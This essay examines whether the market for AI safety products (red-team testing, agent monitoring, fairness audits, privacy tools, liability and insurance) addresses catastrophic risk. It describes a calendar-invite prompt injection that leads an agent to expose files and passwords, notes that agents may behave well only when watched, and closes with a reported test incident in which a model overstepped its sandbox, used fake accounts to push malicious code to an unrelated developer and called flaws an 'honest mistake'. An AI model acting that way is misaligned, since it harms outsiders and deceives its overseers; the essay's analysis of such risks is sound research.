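Red-team testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. F5, a company that manages and protects network traffic, bought CalypsoAI in 2025 partly for a service that tries more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and turns the results into a risk score. Lakera gets many of its attacks from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and Check Point counts more than 80 million attack patterns from the game. Dreadnode's platform tests more than prompts. According to Deutscher,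 it launches simulated cyberattacks using more than 100 tactics, examines the servers that connect an agent to its tools, and ranks the weaknesses by severity.

Evaluators of frontier models also test for wrong aims, for instance by giving a model a task where cheating would help it succeed and seems unlikely to be detected. The announcements by Cisco, F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike describe tests for what an attacker could make a system do, but hardly cover what it might do on its own.

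Agent monitoring comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. On 3 December 2026, F5 said it would buy Zenity, which specialises in such monitoring, for about $700 million. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) quotes an example from Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. An agent reads the instruction during its normal work and then exposes files and passwords from every system it can reach. A conventional firewall does not flag the attack, because "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed".

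Zenity's platform works out what each agent is for and what it can reach, then limits its behaviour. It can enforce those limits only as far as the software running the agent allows, and agents often move between platforms. F5 sits in the path of the agent's traffic, so it can block a hidden instruction while the agent continues the rest of its task.

A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its task is useful against a wrong aim because it can catch a departure whatever the cause. F5 lists an agent "acting beyond its authorized scope" among the risks, beside prompt injection and data leaks. F5 and Zenity plan to train their behavioural models on the traffic that F5 sees, to give the controls a baseline of normal behaviour. That works well for a well-behaved agent that an attacker later hijacks. But if an agent has had a wrong aim since its first day, its misbehaviour is part of that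 baseline. An agent might also behave well only while it believes that someone is watching.

CrowdStrike has added an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. People who worry about catastrophe have long wanted a dependable off switch, and CrowdStrike is selling one to ordinary businesses. It still relies on an administrator noticing the problem in time, and on the agent running only where the administrator can reach it.

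These products put controls around a model without changing its aims. Customers have good reason to prefer such controls, because they can keep them when they change suppliers. The research firm Gartner, which F5 quotes in its announcement, advises companies to stay independent of any single model or host. A vendor that treats every model as interchangeable can limit the effects of a wrong aim, but only a developer with access to the model can correct the aim itself.

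BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety, makes much the same distinction in its list of products a start-up might sell. It suggests filters and monitoring for enterprises, and red-team testing for companies that build applications. It lists tools for understanding a model's internal workings under frontier models, where there are only a handful of possible customers.

### What the acquisitions show

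Larger companies have been buying AI security start-ups steadily since 2024. Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, and F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike announced deals that September. In April 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026) added Koi, which protects computers where employees run coding agents. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI and, about 15 months later, agreed to pay nearly four times as much for Zenity.

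The buyers say they are responding to customers. Anand Oswal, who runs network security at Palo Alto Networks, said that customers "are asking for a partner who can secure their entire AI ecosystem at scale". Almost any executive announcing a purchase would say this, but the company also named the government contractor Leidos and TELUS Digital as early users of its AI security platform. The spending is stronger evidence of demand than the quotation, because F5 would not spend $700 million on a product it expected nobody to want.

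But a purchase price reflects expected sales, and current sales may be small. F5 told investors that CalypsoAI would be "immaterial" to its revenue and operating results. The deals are also a small share of security mergers and acquisitions. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

Some of the buyers are not security companies. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey, Guardrails helps teams find where their agents "stray from intended behavior", and its founders and staff will join Harvey's engineers. This is good evidence for Faculty's view that safety tools help with ordinary AI work, since Harvey wanted the team for its own product. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes red-team tests, to build security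 testing into its platform for business customers. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, bought Chatterbox Labs for its safety tests and filters, which it described as "security for AI".

That change of label probably helps sales. Businesses already have a security budget and someone in charge of it, whereas few have a budget for preventing a loss of human control. Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in safety start-ups, hopes that AI safety will follow the path of cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry. But in *How profits can drive AI safety* he concedes, against his financial interest, that existential threats from misaligned systems are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

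### Fairness and the four-fifths test

Faculty said that businesses demand fairness because they do not want to be sued. For an employer in the United States, the usual starting point is the four-fifths test, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares the rates at which a selection procedure accepts people from different groups. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination.

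Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 100 of the men (50%) and 70 of the women (35%). Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the test flags the tool. The employer may still be able to defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

The test is easy to apply but quite crude. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, selecting ten men and seven women would have produced the same ratio, and chance alone often produces a gap that small. With a large enough pool, a useless tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

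New York City requires some employers to publish this ratio. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary, including the impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

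The law also led Eticas, the company of Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, to develop a software product that automates the audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), describes problems with the law's metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an employer may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

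Few employers seem to have bought an audit, or at least published one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that decides it is exempt need not tell anyone, so an outsider cannot distinguish an exempt company from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

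The city did not do much better with its official powers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because a candidate who receives no notice has no way of knowing there is anything to complain about.

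Customers therefore pay for fairness, but much of the demand depends on a credible threat of enforcement or a lawsuit. When that threat is weak, many employers apparently don't pay for it.

### Does fairness work bear on catastrophe?

There is a fairly strong case that the demand for fairness does not overlap with catastrophic risk. Fairness tests measure how a system's benefits and errors fall on different groups, so a system that harmed everybody equally would pass them. They also need many past decisions to compare, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio for an event that happens once. An engineer trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to know what a system will do in new situations, and last year's hiring rates provide almost no information about that.

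Defenders of fairness work can reply that it deals with a small version of the same problem, because both require people to state what a system should value and then check whether it does. Stating it is harder than it looks. If exactly 100 of the men and 70 of the women in the earlier screening example were qualified, and the tool selected precisely those people, it would be perfectly accurate for both sexes and so pass the test of equal accuracy, but it would fail the four-fifths test. To pass, it would have to select ten unqualified women or turn away 13 qualified men. Better technology can't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which standard the tool should meet, and also whether the employer's idea of "qualified" was fair.

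Checking is hard because a company can't directly measure what it wants, a problem that also applies to much more powerful systems. A company that wants good employees trains its hiring tool on something it can measure, such as whom recruiters chose in the past. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned to imitate a history of hiring mostly men. The cheating programmer similarly learned to satisfy the measure instead of the purpose behind it.

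The reply is right about the research, and people who have worked on these problems probably have habits that are useful for studying systems with wrong aims. The reply is much less convincing about what customers buy. An employer in New York pays for a yearly calculation, based on past decisions, of a ratio that the city has already chosen. That purchase doesn't include the hard work of deciding what the system should value.

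Local Law 144 may be more useful as a trial of compulsory audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as an example of difficulties that affect AI audits generally. A law on frontier models could easily produce null compliance again, with far more at stake, if it let each lab decide whether it was covered or left auditors to negotiate their own access.

### Privacy and theft

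Customers fear that a model may reveal something from its training data, or that someone might extract confidential information from a running system. The second fear has grown now that employees paste documents into chatbots and companies give agents access to their files.

Vendors sell software to prevent data leaks. It scans a model's inputs and outputs, blocks anything that looks like a card number or a trade secret, and keeps a record for auditors. F5 says CalypsoAI's logs help customers comply with the GDPR and the AI Act. Pangea's product also shows a company's security team which chatbots employees use, and can block uses the company considers risky.

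For training data, the strongest protection is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record makes very little difference to the finished model. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

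P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

When ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Anyone who studies the model can therefore learn very little about whether that person was in the data, let alone what the record contained. Engineers achieve this by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

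Engineers worried about catastrophe have other secrets to protect, most importantly a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Engineers also need to protect dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible.

Privacy demands overlap considerably with catastrophic risk where the task is to stop information from leaving. Strict limits on access, encryption, and alarms for unusually large transfers protect both medical records and model weights. They would also hinder an AI system that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Some research overlaps too. Unlearning, which Faculty piloted as a way to remove dangerous knowledge, began largely as a way for companies to delete a person's data from a trained model.

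The privacy software a hospital buys protects patient records but not a frontier model's weights, which the hospital generally doesn't have. The lab has to pay to secure those itself. Differential privacy also doesn't help with dangerous knowledge. It hides information that depends on a single record, but facts about viruses appear in many, so a model could keep every patient's records private and still explain how to start an epidemic.

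Privacy can even make catastrophe harder to prevent. To catch someone who is gradually assembling instructions for a weapon, a lab needs to keep conversations and look for patterns across them. Some business customers, for good reasons, want their AI supplier to keep no record of what they send, and a lab that agrees gives up evidence it might later need.

Customers will generally pay for robustness, fairness and privacy, though they are most willing to pay for protection against attackers and need the most legal pressure to pay for fairness. The ratings below describe how closely customers' demands match those of an engineer concerned about catastrophic risk. They do not cover whether the products would still work on much more capable systems.

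| Property | Who pays, and for what | Overlap with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Engineers, to find bugs; lenders and risk committees, to justify decisions; companies, to reassure users | Moderate for finding bugs, low for the rest |
| Robustness | Companies that deploy models and agents, to prevent breakdowns, attacks and unauthorised actions | High for attacks, moderate for agents that exceed their task, low for a system that conceals a wrong aim |
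| Fairness | Employers and lenders, to comply with the law and avoid lawsuits | Low, though the research has more in common with work on wrong aims |
| Privacy | Companies that hold personal or confidential data, to prevent leaks | Moderate for security against theft, low for protecting individual records |

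## How much safety a profit-seeking firm will buy

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, but profit can fund the prevention of a catastrophe only if companies also spend enough. One reasonable standard is to keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. A company that maximises profit already follows this rule, except that it counts only the harm it will have to pay for. Any other harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

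*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Drivers have good reason to pay for better brakes, which also protect pedestrians. But pedestrians have no part in the sale, so unless the law intervenes, neither the driver nor the manufacturer has a financial reason to take full account of their safety.

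### Market forces, liability and regulation

Companies usually invest in safety because of market forces, liability or regulation. Askell and colleagues argue that all three apply to AI companies, but more weakly than in other industries.

Market forces protect customers who can recognise a dangerous product, because they will refuse to buy it or will pay less for it. Few buyers of AI can do this, since even experts struggle to predict how a complex model will fail. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor strategy if the first accident is irreversible. Market forces also do little for people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of people using AI to generate intimate images of others without their consent. The company that supplied the software may not lose any sales as a result.

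Liability encourages companies to take precautions by letting victims recover their losses in court, if the court can establish who was responsible and the company can afford to pay. Ordinary tort and contract law already apply to AI companies, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but a harm is hard to trace to one design choice when a developer, an application builder, a business and a user all contributed to it. Future generations can't sue, and some losses may be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

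Regulation can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, but regulators have to understand a fast-moving technology and deal with companies that can move abroad. In 2019, Askell and colleagues found few rules specifically for AI. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could list several, including the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on safety disclosures and incident reports, and a South Korean law on high-impact systems. They thought it was too early to tell whether these laws reduced risk, and most risk management was still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will respond if their models become dangerous. The frameworks typically lack the numerical limits on risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

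### A catastrophe bigger than the company

A simple example shows how far a company's interest in safety can fall short of society's. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose that a company can spend *s* billion dollars on safety, and that a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion then has a probability of 0.01/(1 + *s*). With no spending, the probability is 1%, and the first billion halves it. Society wants the lowest total of spending and expected harm, which in billions of dollars is:

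*s* + 1,000 × 0.01/(1 + *s*) = *s* + 10/(1 + *s*)

The total is lowest when another dollar of spending prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. This happens when (1 + *s*)² = 10, so society would choose *s* = 2.16, or about $2.2 billion.

The company's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not have to compensate victims from their other assets. If the company is worth $400 billion, that is the most it can lose, so it minimises *s* + 4/(1 + *s*) and spends $1 billion on safety. A company worth $100 billion minimises *s* + 1/(1 + *s*) and spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar in expected losses.

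Once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, any further damage doesn't change how much the company will spend on safety. If the catastrophe cost $10,000 billion, society would want to spend $9 billion, but the larger company would still spend $1 billion and the smaller one nothing.

Suppose the larger company also faces an ordinary failure, such as a faulty product that would cost it $40 billion in refunds and damages. The probability is 0.1/(1 + *s*), and the company would bear the whole cost. The expected harm is 4/(1 + *s*), so the company again spends $1 billion, and this time society would choose the same amount. The profit motive works well for failures of this kind, which fits Faculty's experience with its clients. But the company spends the same on both problems, even though the expected cost of the catastrophe without any precautions is two and a half times as high.

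Competition can make the shortfall worse. Askell and colleagues argue that when being first is very valuable, each company has a reason to cut safety work to move faster, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. They may all end up with riskier products and roughly the same positions in the race. If each dollar of safety work in the example also causes a delay that shifts a dollar of profit to a competitor, safety costs the larger company twice as much. It then minimises 2*s* + 4/(1 + *s*) and spends only $0.41 billion. The best amount for society is still $2.16 billion, because the lost profit only moves to another company.

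| Who decides | Total to minimise ($ billion) | Spending ($ billion) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | *s* + 10/(1 + *s*) | 2.16 | 0.32% |
| Company worth $400 billion | *s* + 4/(1 + *s*) | 1 | 0.5% |
| The same company in a race | 2*s* + 4/(1 + *s*) | 0.41 | 0.71% |
| Company worth $100 billion | *s* + 1/(1 + *s*) | 0 | 1% |

Such races are not inevitable. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure have together made unsafe drugs expensive enough to prevent a collapse in standards. They acknowledge that a company can do well by entering a market late and learning from the leader's research, in which case speed matters less.

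They regard a company that cares only about profit as a worst case, because the people who run, fund and work for real companies usually care whether they hurt anyone. That is a fair objection to the example, and some companies may well spend more on safety than it predicts. But they would be spending the extra money out of conscience, not because it was profitable.

### When a company's clients compete

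Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. One can imagine travel agencies that use it for customer service. The model makes each agency cheaper to run, but it may also give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency's reputation then suffers. The companies act in this order:

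1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each client negotiates the fee that it will pay for the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety work to add for its own purposes.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Each company tries to maximise its profit at every step, knowing what has happened so far and anticipating what will follow. The cost to a client of producing one unit is

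*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *n* is the amount of useful safety data behind the client's version of the model. The cost that would remain even with perfect training is *a*, while *b* is the additional cost of accidents that more data could prevent. The exponent β determines how quickly this additional cost falls. If *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and β is 1, then the cost is 18 when *n* is 1, 14 when *n* is 2, and 12 when *n* is 4. Each doubling of the data halves the avoidable cost, so further safety work becomes less and less worthwhile.

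The provider's data helps every client, but each client's own data is more relevant to its work. Tsoy represents this by raising the amount of provider data to a power ρ between 0 and 1 before adding the amount of client data. If ρ is 0.5, 100 examples from the provider count as much as ten from the client.

The clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing from the move. In Tsoy's equations, if two clients sell moderately similar products, each one's profit is a third more sensitive to its own costs than the industry's profit is. With five such clients, it is more than twice as sensitive. (Here "moderately similar" means a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0,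 for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones.)

This is overinvestment only from the industry's point of view. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds consumers' benefits from the products but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. Even by that measure, clients with moderately similar products invest too much only if there are more than seven of them. Competition also reduces each client's profits, and a client with less business gains less from preventing accidents. More competitors can therefore mean less safety work overall.

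The provider may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose it can bargain for half of each client's gain, charges a subscription, and has data with a ρ of 0.5. It then invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the clients still do some safety work of their own. The clients would all benefit if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already invested.

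In that case the clients make up the shortfall themselves, so the number of accidents stays the same, but the industry pays more than necessary to prevent them. When there are many clients, however, the provider may do so much to prevent accidents that the clients do nothing, and any shortfall then leads to more accidents.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the equations would be a poor guide to them. In the equations, accidents increase in proportion to how much the clients use the model and become steadily rarer as safety data accumulates. Accidents lead to fines or lost reputation for the clients, but none is large enough to bankrupt them. A catastrophe might happen only once, perhaps during testing, before any client had used the model, and neither the clients nor the provider could pay for the damage.

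The disagreement with Askell and colleagues about competition is therefore smaller than it seems. Travel agencies may compete to prevent chatbot failures that annoy their customers, even while the labs that supply them race to release more dangerous models. A buyer who sees the agencies' chatbots improve every year would learn very little about whether the labs are releasing models safely.

### Rules that backfire

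If the market supplies too little safety, a government could set a minimum, but setting it for the wrong company may make matters worse, according to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand.

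In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer knows that the specialist has to meet this requirement even without help, so it stops contributing. The specialist does all the work at a cost of 0.24, receives 0.245 and barely makes a profit. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so it is better off than before, while the product is less safe.

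Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak requirement on the specialist always has this effect, provided that both companies receive some of the revenue. They also found that requirements on both companies can avoid it. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each adds 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. The product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise, because each would have profited by doing less than it had agreed. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

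In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for the provider or the clients never reduces the total amount of safety work, although a very strict one can lead clients to give up the technology or drive the provider out of business. The models probably differ because of when the parties negotiate. The developer in Laufer and colleagues' model secures its share of the revenue before it invests, so it loses little by leaving the work to the specialist. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, and clients who expect a large bill for safety will pay less for the model.

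Real contracts could resemble either model. Still, a government that regulates only the hospitals and banks that use AI should at least check whether their suppliers respond by doing less safety work. The danger is greatest when the rule is weak and the supplier's share of the revenue is large.

### Compulsory explanations

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that even requiring companies to explain decisions can harm consumers. They model two companies that sell a product based on AI, such as a loan. Each company decides how much to explain, then sets the quality of its product, and then its price. Each increase in quality costs more than the last, but explanations are free. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in their preferences about explanations. The government chooses a level of explanation, from none to full, and either makes it compulsory or lets each company decide whether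 to offer it.

Requiring some level of explanation often makes society better off in this model, but requiring full explanations can leave both companies and consumers worse off. One reason is that when explanations are optional, one company can serve customers who value them while the other serves people who care more about something else. This lets the companies avoid a price war that neither could sustain, and it gives customers a wider choice of products. A uniform requirement removes some of that variety. Companies can also charge more for a product that customers value more, so higher prices may cancel out much of what consumers gain from the explanations.

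The model unrealistically assumes that explanations are free, but this does not weaken the argument against requiring them, because a requirement would be harder to justify if they cost money. The assumption that customers know what they are buying matters more. Customers in the model can see each product's quality and price, but real applicants can seldom judge whether an explanation is true, so companies have little reason to compete on accuracy. Requiring explanations would not solve this problem unless somebody checked them.

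In the model, an explanation is also part of what the customer buys, but credit law requires lenders to give explanations to applicants they have refused, who have bought nothing. The model also leaves out people outside the sale, who might benefit if an explanation helped a regulator discover discrimination or an engineer find a dangerous fault. The result is a good reason not to assume that more explanation always helps customers. Because the model omits benefits to outsiders, it is little help in judging how much explanation society needs to prevent a catastrophe.

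### Making companies pay

The most direct remedy for an externality is to make the company that causes the harm pay for it, but the effect depends on how a government does this. Tsoy found that transferring existing liability from clients to the provider only raises the provider's fees. New liability increases safety work if companies can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces their profits, which gives them less reason to invest.

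Increasing a company's liability for a catastrophe doesn't make it more careful if the smaller liability would already bankrupt it. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion behaves the same whether the law makes it liable for $100 billion or $1,000 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether compulsory insurance could solve this problem. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and so has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

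Suppose the $100 billion company has to insure itself against the entire $1,000 billion loss. If the insurer can see how much the company spends on safety, and sets the premium equal to the expected loss, the premium is 10/(1 + *s*) billion dollars. The company now minimises *s* + 10/(1 + *s*), as society would, and spends $2.16 billion on safety instead of nothing. It pays for the risk in advance through the premium, so it never needs to have $1,000 billion itself.

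Insurance's effect on safety spending depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the premium is the same regardless of care, insurance gives the company no new reason to spend on safety and can weaken the reason it already had. The larger company in the example spent $1 billion to prevent a $40 billion failure because it would have borne the loss. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would spend nothing. This tendency to take less care when insured is called moral hazard.

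Insurers have several ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, charge careful customers less, inspect their work, and refuse to cover anyone who ignores a safety standard. They may also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. Some also pay for research. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, work that millions of drivers would find hard to organise themselves. An insurer of AI companies could similarly fund safety research that benefits all its customers and spread the cost among them.

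But insurers have also failed at this. Trout describes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, and of others that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of preventing accidents. Studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose, but also some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

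Trout expects insurance to make the least difference to small product failures, because customers already punish companies for those. It could do more about large accidents that harm outsiders, such as Trout's example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. But companies are more likely to want insurance against the small failures. A retailer may insure itself against a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, while a judgment-proof lab has no financial reason to insure against losses it would never pay. Insurance policies also typically exclude catastrophic risks, so a lab that did want such cover might not find it.

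Trout therefore recommends that the law require only a few major AI developers to carry insurance, and only against catastrophic risks, leaving routine risks to the ordinary insurance market. A single specialised insurer would cover all of these developers. It would preferably be a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures, so that each developer would have a financial interest in the others' safety. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer it owned outright, since it would be paying premiums to itself. Trout prefers this to a broad requirement with shallow cover, which would include many more companies but do little about the largest risks.

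The main practical difficulty is that no ordinary insurer could pay out $1,000 billion. If the law required the $100 billion company to buy only $50 billion of cover, with a premium that reflected its precautions, it would have $150 billion at stake and would spend about $0.22 billion on safety, only a tenth of what society would choose. Pricing is also difficult, because insurers have no past claims from which to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Insurance is also designed for accidents, and Trout does not expect it to replace the police in dealing with deliberate attacks.

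An insurer's inspectors would need an incentive to do their work well, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a related proposal in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. In the paper's model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see this before they decide how careful to be. If regulators are paid only a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a good regulator that deters companies from taking risks earns nothing, because there is no one to catch. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and the companies go back to taking risks.

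Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators regularly unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. An insurer already works on roughly these terms, since it collects premiums regularly and pays out when something goes wrong. An insurer that covers car accidents soon learns whether its inspections are any good, but one that covers catastrophes could collect premiums for decades before it found out.

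## Whether tools made for today's customers work on more capable systems

Customers, regulators and insurers can all lead companies to spend more on safety tools, but the spending prevents a catastrophe only if the tools work on the systems that could cause one. In 2019 Faculty expected explainability and robustness tools to work on much more complex algorithms, but it did not explain why. That expectation has been partly tested in the seven years since.

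In 2019 a typical commercial model did a single job, such as scoring a loan application. Companies now use agents that write software or search the internet for hours at a time. Faculty's skills transferred well, since it went on to test frontier models for OpenAI and the UK government. The explanation tools from 2019 have transferred less well. Shapley values need a fixed list of features that people understand. An agent that has worked for ten hours may have taken hundreds of steps, and its inputs include everything it read along the way. Software can still estimate how much each word of a prompt affected the next word of the answer, but a manager would not learn from thousands of such estimates why the agent had opened a fake account.

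Post-hoc explanations will therefore keep working only for systems that make separate decisions from a manageable number of meaningful inputs. Banks and hospitals will probably use such systems for years. The method also requires the model to treat artificial cases the same way as real ones. The models that Slack and colleagues built to mislead these explanations needed a purpose-built detector to distinguish artificial cases from real ones, but a more capable model might do so without one.

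### Hobbhahn's case for transfer

*The case for AGI safety products*, by Marius Hobbhahn, argues for transfer in much more detail than Faculty did. It concludes that some products can make money and also make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, meaningfully safer. Hobbhahn has a financial interest in this conclusion as the head of Apollo Research, which sells monitoring tools for coding agents. The paper's examples include Goodfire's interpretability tools, the attack-testing company Gray Swan, and the insurer that employs Trout.

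Much of the argument is about whether future systems will resemble present ones. Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to come from a version of today's methods. It would still be a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), trained first on a huge amount of data and then by trial and error on longer and longer tasks. Breakthroughs in memory or continual learning would add to this method without replacing it. If that is right, Faculty's high-friction horseshoes problem has largely gone away, because engineers already have an early model of the car.

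Hobbhahn also argues that some tools would still work if model designs changed. Software for running tests hardly depends on what is inside the model. Computer security depends more on what a system can access than on how it works. Even if future models stop reasoning in readable English, they will probably keep using readable code to interact with other software for some time, and monitors could still read that code.

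The rest of the argument concerns transfer in problem space, meaning that customers' problems resemble the extreme ones. A bank worries that its chatbot will leak secrets or fall for a jailbreak, while a frontier lab worries that a model working inside the company will scheme, pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn thinks these problems overlap in a couple of situations. Sometimes the obstacle is the lack of a good method, such as a well-calibrated monitor, which is easy to apply to a different kind of failure once someone has developed it. Sometimes the ordinary solution helps directly, as when limits on what employees can access also limit what a misaligned model can access.

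To reduce catastrophic risk, a tool has to keep working on more capable systems and address dangerous behavior such as scheming. An employer could calculate New York's impact ratio for any future hiring system, but the ratio would not detect scheming. A method for detecting deception has the opposite weakness if it works on one model but not on the next.

Hobbhahn compares safety work to solar power, which first needed scientists and later needed manufacturers, and thinks parts of AI safety have reached the later stage. Since late 2024 researchers have been able to study "baby versions" of failures that were previously theoretical, and companies that sell tools see more real failures than a university does. The essay concedes that many kinds of safety research would gain nothing from having to make a profit, and that a company can be "pulled sideways" towards whatever sells soonest. Hobbhahn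 regards the monitoring of agents as the clearest case of work that carries over to more capable systems. Hobbhahn's company, Apollo, sells such monitoring, but the prices that F5 and CrowdStrike have paid suggest that Hobbhahn is at least right about the demand.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The main objection to relying on today's tools for more capable systems is that these systems may recognise a test and behave differently. A loan model gives the same applicant the same score whether a bank or an auditor runs it, but a capable agent may work out from small details that it is being tested. If developers reward good behaviour in tests, a model could learn to behave well when it notices one, even without malice.

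The objection matters most for evaluation software. This software writes scenarios, runs a model through them and scores what it does, so it otherwise transfers easily to newer models. That is enough to measure what a model can do. As the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains, a test of alignment has to establish whether the model will actually misbehave when it has the opportunity, which is a much harder scientific problem. Evaluation software can establish this only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour outside them.

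UK AISI learned how difficult this is in July 2026, when it was testing how well models could hack. One of them was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the most capable model it had trained and offered only to a few trusted partners. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

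According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the rate for Mythos 5 at nine out of 43 runs.

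In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get the data by permitted means. It then chose a real developer's software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developer had no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 evaded the site's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. The developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

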